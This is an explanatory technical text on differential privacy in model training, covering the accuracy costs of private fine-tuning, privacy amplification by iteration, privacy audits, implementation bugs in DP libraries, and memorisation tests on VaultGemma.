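For language models, the loss of accuracy includes false statements. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 on AI and 231 on science that were written after the model's original training data ended. They then asked it to write an article for each of those titles. FactScore, an automated tool, split the results into single claims and checked them against the real article. The table gives the average percentage of supported claims, including for models without fine-tuning.

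| Model | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J before fine-tuning | 32.9 | 52.1 |
| GPT-J, fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7 | 56.1 |
| GPT-J, fine-tuned at ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| GPT-J, fine-tuned at ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 51.9 | 50.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 49.4 | 50.3 |
| VaultGemma | 43.2 | 39.5 |
| GPT-2 XL (the 1.5-billion-parameter version) | 27.7 | 39.1 |

Fine-tuning without privacy added 4 to 5 points. With private fine-tuning at ε = 8, the gain disappeared on AI topics and shrank to about a third on science. Five computer science students checked claims from 30 of the AI articles. In the half where both models had scored well, they found support for 54% of the non-private model's claims and 32% of the private model's, so the automated scores may understate the difference. Private fine-tuning did not noticeably damage what GPT-J already knew.

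VaultGemma scored lower than all the non-private Gemma models, including Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same mixture of data but has twice as many parameters. On the science articles, VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2 XL, even though VaultGemma's training data probably included the articles and GPT-2 XL came out before any of them existed.

Low excess risk does not guarantee that a language model generates accurate statements. On many science topics, the model fine-tuned at ε = 16 had a lower loss on real articles than the non-private model, but the articles it generated contained more errors. Ramesh and colleagues found that private models spread probability over more possible next words, which makes a wrong word more likely.

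Another experiment tested how often a fact has to appear before a private model learns it. The training data repeated each invented fact, such as the capital of a fictional place, up to 60 times per pass for 15 passes. Without noise, a pretrained GPT-2 learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, it needed 60 repetitions per pass, and at ε = 13 or below, it learned none of the facts. A GPT-2 with random initial weights needed more repetitions and learned nothing under strict guarantees.

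These thresholds probably don't carry over to large models. The experiment had only 30 different facts, in 580 sentences per pass. A bigger dataset allows bigger batches, which means less noise in the average gradient at the same ε. VaultGemma, trained at ε = 2, answered 11% of the trivia questions, so it did learn some facts. But the privacy guarantee is meant to hide a fact that appears in only one or two sequences, so a model can't learn such a fact reliably at a small ε, wherever the noise is added.

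## How closely the proved guarantee matches real leakage

Two models with the same ε can leak very different amounts of information, because their privacy proofs may assume attackers who see different things. Under local differential privacy, ε limits what someone can learn from one person's noisy record. In the worked example, an outsider who sees only the average of the 10,000 noisy feature vectors learns far less. One record moves the average by at most 0.0002, and the noise in the average is 485 times as large. The exact Gaussian test then gives ε ≈ 0.005 instead of 1.

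With output perturbation, ε covers only the weights the developer releases, so the proof can overstate the leakage only if its sensitivity bound is too large. The bound of 0.02 uses only the regulariser's curvature of 0.01. If the records raised the total curvature to 0.015 in every direction, as assumed for objective perturbation, one record could move the weights by at most about 0.013.

The usual proof for DP-SGD assumes an attacker who sees the weights after every step, but most developers release only the final weights. If the final weights leak less than the whole sequence, DP-SGD adds more noise than necessary.

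### Amplification by iteration

Vitaly Feldman, Ilya Mironov, Kunal Talwar and Abhradeep Thakurta proved in 2018 that the last iterate can leak much less for convex losses, an effect they called privacy amplification by iteration.

If two runs use data that differ in one record, the step that uses this record leaves the two sets of weights at most some distance s apart. As in the sensitivity bound for SGD, later steps on a smooth convex loss do not widen this gap if the learning rate is at most 2 divided by the largest curvature. *Mitigating Privacy-Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Federated Learning via f-Differential Privacy* (2025) restates this condition. Each later step also adds fresh noise, which helps to hide the gap.

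In *Privacy of the last iterate in cyclically-traversed DP-SGD on nonconvex composite losses*, Kong and Ribero (2025) explain how the proof accounts for this noise. Shifting a Gaussian draw by a distance a adds a privacy loss proportional to a². The proof closes the gap s in equal parts over the k remaining steps, so the total loss is proportional to k · (s/k)² = s²/k, rather than to s² if it closed the gap all at once.

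The benefit depends on when a record appears. In one pass over the worked example, with 100 batches in a fixed order, 100 noise draws hide a record in the first batch, so its privacy loss ρ is 100 times smaller. Only one draw hides a record in the last batch, so its ρ is unchanged. The guarantee has to hold for every record, so a single pass does not improve it.

When training makes several passes over the data, each use of a record except the last is followed by a full pass of noise. With E passes of ℓ batches, Kong and Ribero's bound for a convex loss without clipping grows as 1 + E/ℓ, while the bound from composition grows as E. For 100 passes of 100 batches, these are 2 and 100, ignoring constants, so Kong and Ribero's bound would allow about seven times less noise for the same guarantee.

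Strong convexity limits how much the last iterate leaks, even when every step uses all the data. For example, with a quadratic loss that has curvature 0.01 in every direction and a learning rate of 2, each step multiplies the influence of earlier gradients and noise by 0.98. The last iterate leaks as much as 76 published steps after 100 steps of training, and as much as 99 after 1,000. It never leaks more than that, however long training continues. With a linear loss, the influence of earlier gradients and noise doesn't shrink. The record's influence on the final weights grows with the number of steps T and the noise grows with √T, so hiding the earlier iterates doesn't reduce leakage.

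Kong and Ribero also cover smooth non-convex losses, for which a step can widen the gap by a factor above 1. If that factor is 1.05, the figure of 2 for 100 passes rises to about 10. Clipping can also widen the gap, because clipped gradients need not be the gradients of any convex loss. In Kong and Ribero's analysis, the factor then tends to √2 even for nearly convex losses, which raises the figure to about 51. Logistic regression avoids this problem because its clipped gradients are still the gradients of a convex loss.

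Another of their bounds does not grow with the number of steps, but it requires the weights to stay in a bounded region. For 100 passes, it improves on composition only if the region is less than about nine times as wide as the distance one record can move the weights in one step. Neural network weights usually move much farther than that during training.

### A loss function that stores every step

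Annamalai (2024), in *It's Our Loss*, proved that no such gain holds for all non-convex losses. The proof constructs a loss for which the last iterate leaks as much as all the iterates together. The model has a single weight, and the gradient at each step works as follows:

1. Split the current weight into its higher digits, which hold a running score, and its lower digits, which hold the latest noisy update.
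2. Calculate how strongly that update suggests that the target record was in the batch, and add the result to the score.
3. Write the new score into the higher digits and remove the old update from the lower ones.

Clipping would normally prevent such a large change to the weight. Annamalai avoids this limit by using ten billion identical records, each contributing a tiny share of the change. After the last step, the weight holds the total score, which is the best evidence an attacker could extract from the full sequence. In 10,000 runs at proved values of ε from 1 to 10, the measured leakage matched the proved value each time, although Annamalai did not compute confidence intervals for the error rates.

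Nobody would train a useful model with this loss function, because it contains the noise level and the sampling rate. The construction rules out a theorem that guarantees lower leakage for every loss. Annamalai leaves open whether the losses used for ordinary neural networks have properties that would reduce the leakage.

### Measuring leakage with an audit

*Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) defines an audit as a procedure that takes a training algorithm, its settings and a confidence level, and returns a lower bound on the privacy parameter ε. If the bound is higher than the claimed ε, the claim is false at that level of confidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) describes using audits to check that an implementation meets its guarantee and to estimate how much it really leaks.

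The auditor usually trains many models, half of them with one extra record, called a canary. The auditor then guesses whether each model was trained on the canary, for instance by checking whether its loss on the canary is unusually low. For a given ε, differential privacy limits how low the rates of false alarms and misses can both be, so the measured rates give a lower bound on ε.

Audits need many models to detect a large ε. Suppose an auditor trains 200 models with the canary and 200 without, and the test classifies all 400 correctly. With 95% confidence, each error rate could be as high as 1.5%, so the audit can only show that ε is at least 4.2. Showing that ε is at least 10 would take about 66,000 models trained without the canary, with no false alarms. Many audits therefore assume that the errors follow a Gaussian curve and extrapolate from fewer models. This gives higher estimates,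 but without the same formal support.

A low audit result is also hard to interpret, because a better canary or test might find more leakage. When auditors can see every iterate and insert gradients directly, their lower bounds come close to the proved ε, so the standard analysis of DP-SGD is accurate for the attacker it assumes.

### Leakage from the last iterate in practice

Steinke, Nasr and colleagues (2024), in *The Last Iterate Advantage*, estimate the leakage of the last iterate by treating the loss as linear. The final weights are then a sum of gradients and noise, and the attacker has to distinguish two distributions:

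- without the record, a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ²T
- with the record, the same distribution shifted by the number of batches that included the record

Here T is the number of steps, σ is the noise multiplier, and the clipping norm is 1. The estimate is an exact guarantee for linear losses. Steinke and colleagues chose linear losses because existing audits find the most leakage when the canary's gradient stays the same throughout training.

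They compared the estimate with audits of an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and of Google's Gemma 2 language model fine-tuned on conversations.

| Model | Batch size | Proved ε | Estimated ε | Audited ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 4,096 | 8 | 6.3 | 1.7 |
| Image classifier | 512 | 12 | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Image classifier | 256 | 14 | 6.7 | 1.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 2,048 | 8 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
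| Gemma 2 | 1,024 | 14 | 6.1 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 2 | 512 | 26 | 6.0 | 2.0 |

The proved ε rises steeply as batches shrink, but the estimated and audited values hardly change. The image classifier's accuracy stayed between 78% and 80%. If the estimate were proved to be a valid bound, developers could use small batches and save much of the computation that private training now needs.

The effect could be large for VaultGemma. A given sequence entered about four of its 100,000 batches, while the noise, with a multiplier of 0.614 at each step, added up to a standard deviation of 194 over the run. Under the linear assumption, this gives an ε below 0.2, compared with the proved 2.0. Nobody has shown that the assumption holds for a language model.

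Steinke and colleagues also found cases where the estimate is too low. In a three-step run with a quadratic regulariser, the linear estimate was 2.222 and the true ε was 2.274. In most of the settings they tested, training with such a regulariser leaked less than the estimate, and any excess was at most about 3%. With deliberately constructed training data, however, the last iterate leaked as much as the standard analysis allows.

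### Lower audits under the same proof

*Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) changes DP-SGD to reduce the audited leakage without weakening the proof. After each pass over the data, the modified algorithm removes the few records in each class with the largest gradients. The size of a record's gradient depends only on that record and the noisy weights, so removing the k records with the largest gradients from each of two neighbouring datasets leaves the datasets neighbours, and the usual composition argument still applies.

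The table gives the audited ε for small networks with a proved ε of 10.

| Canary | Images | DP-SGD | DP-SGD with filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered to look like another class | CIFAR-10 | 1.14 | 0.07 |
| Altered to look like another class | MNIST | 3.03 | 0 |
| Wrong label | CIFAR-10 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Wrong label | MNIST | 2.45 | 0.69 |
| Built from the data's least common direction | CIFAR-10 | 2.93 | 0 |
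| Built from the data's least common direction | MNIST | 3.46 | 0 |

Filtering removed 8% to 10% of the training images and lowered test accuracy by less than one percentage point in these runs. But a canary is designed to be an unusual record, so a filter for unusual records is likely to remove it. The audit then measures how well the filter finds canaries and reveals less about the records that stay in the training set. Modi and colleagues acknowledge that either the true leakage fell or audits of this kind fail to detect some of it.

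A defence tested only against known attacks can fail against a new one. The HAMP defence, which has no differential privacy proof, hides how confident a model is. A later attack that used only the predicted labels still detected 28.5% of training-set members at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Ignoring δ, any differential privacy guarantee for HAMP would therefore need an ε of at least 5.6.

### When real leakage exceeds the proved ε

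Mistakes in proofs or code can make a model leak more than its stated ε allows. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, audited 12 open-source libraries and found 13 privacy violations. Their tool runs a program on two neighbouring datasets with the same random numbers and makes the noise functions return identical outputs both times. Any other part of the program that behaves differently between the two runs is leaking private data. The tool also checks whether the inputs to each noise function differ by more than the declared sensitivity.

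The proved guarantee for output perturbation can fail if the solver stops too far from the exact minimum. In the worked example, stopping at a gradient norm of 0.001 could raise the sensitivity from 0.02 to 0.22. With the planned noise, ε could then be about 12.

Noise on the objective must be scaled using correct bounds for the features. The linear regression code in IBM's Diffprivlib adds noise to the coefficients of the squared loss. That noise should depend on whichever end of a feature's range is further from zero, but the code used only the lower end. For a feature between 0 and 1, it therefore calculated a sensitivity of zero and added no noise to that feature's squared term.

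Cebere and colleagues found similar problems in software that generates synthetic data. One method in the Synthcity library adds no noise at all under certain settings. The MOSTLY AI engine sometimes makes two noisy computations on the same column but counts only one, so the real ε for that column is twice the reported value.

DP-SGD code that shuffles the data but reports the ε for random sampling can also overstate the protection. With 100 batches per pass, random sampling has a 37% chance of leaving a given record out of the whole pass, whereas shuffling always includes it.

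Another error involves the division that turns the noisy sum of gradients into an average. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* that many proofs cover only the sum. If the code divides by the actual batch size, or by an expected batch size calculated from the actual number of records, adding a record changes the divisor and so the size of the released noise. An attacker can estimate the noise level from many coordinates at once.

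Adding a fifth record to a dataset of four makes the noise 20% smaller, which is detectable with 100 coordinates. With 60,000 records, the change is one part in 60,000, and detecting it from a single step would take almost two billion coordinates, although evidence builds up over many steps. Wang and colleagues audited four implementations and found more leakage than claimed in all of them, but they used datasets of only four or five records because larger audits took too much computation. Their calculations suggest that some methods still have a weaker guarantee than claimed at 60,000 records.

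Developers can avoid the problem by fixing the divisor in advance. Cebere and colleagues recommend that users supply the dataset size explicitly or release it with noise. The size never changes under the replace-one convention in the worked example, and VaultGemma's analysis also keeps it constant by treating a missing sequence as a blank one.

Some errors can affect every family. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a program's noise can take only certain values. Some outputs may therefore be possible with one dataset and impossible with its neighbour, which breaks the guarantee however much noise the program adds. Invalid inputs are another weakness. Comparing "not a number" with a limit usually returns false, so a rule that clips values above the limit leaves it unchanged. Of the libraries Cebere and colleagues tested with such inputs, only Google's differential privacy library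 handled them correctly throughout.

The tests found no violations in JAX Privacy, which supplied parts of VaultGemma's training code, or in TensorFlow Privacy. This result applies only to the datasets and program paths tested.

### What VaultGemma memorised

In the *VaultGemma* report, the team tested directly whether the model could reproduce its training text. They gave it 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checked whether it continued with the next 50, counting both exact matches and continuations that differed by up to 10%. They detected no memorisation in VaultGemma, but did detect some in every non-private Gemma model they compared.

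The guarantee implies this result for text that appears once. Let p be the probability that training without a particular sequence produces a model that can recite it. With ε = 2 and δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, adding the sequence raises the probability to at most 7.4p + 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. If nobody could guess the text, p is practically zero, and a million such tests would produce at most about 0.0001 recitations on average.

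The 2026 workshop paper *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, by Diwan, Wang and Alabi, tested models on text that is much easier to memorise. It used 14,460 passages that each appear at least five times in the Pile, a large public text collection, and are always followed by the same text there. The table shows how often each model reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly.

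| Model | One attempt | Five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma | 7.6% | 9.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% | not reported |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9% | 13.6% |
| Gemma 7B | 13.6% | not reported |

Some of the correct continuations may be predictable text, but VaultGemma also completed the second half of a SHA-1 hash, a string of 40 random-looking characters. The chance of guessing those 20 characters is about one in 10²⁴.

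These results are compatible with the guarantee because it protects single sequences, and its protection for a text weakens as more sequences contain that text. The table gives the group privacy bound for different numbers of copies.

| Sequences containing the text | ε | δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 5 | 10 | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10 | 20 | 0.008 |
| 11 | 22 | 0.06 |
| 12 | 24 | 0.46 |
| 13 | 26 | above 1 |

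If an unguessable string has 11 copies in the training data, the bound allows a chance of up to about 6% that the model recites it. With 13 or more copies, δ exceeds 1, so the bound limits nothing. Many of the unguessable strings that VaultGemma recited therefore probably appeared in a dozen or more training sequences. Diwan and colleagues could not check this because Google has not released the training data.

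They also looked for personal information with 200 short prompts that combined a common first name with a phrase such as "Email address of". For two prompts (1%), they confirmed through a web search that the answer matched a real person. They say this is "not calibrated evidence of memorization", because they do not know whether the details were in the training data.

The 1% figure is also less precise than it seems. The prompts combined six phrases with ten names, and the model always gave its most likely answer, so the 200 queries can have produced at most 60 different answers. Some answers could also be right without memorisation, since many organisations build email addresses from people's names by a standard pattern.

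The guarantee does not rule out that the model memorised these details, because contact details on a public website can appear on many pages, and each page can end up in a different training sequence. VaultGemma's ε of 2 gives no meaningful protection to someone whose phone number appears in 20 sequences, while a detail that appears in only one sequence has the full guarantee.
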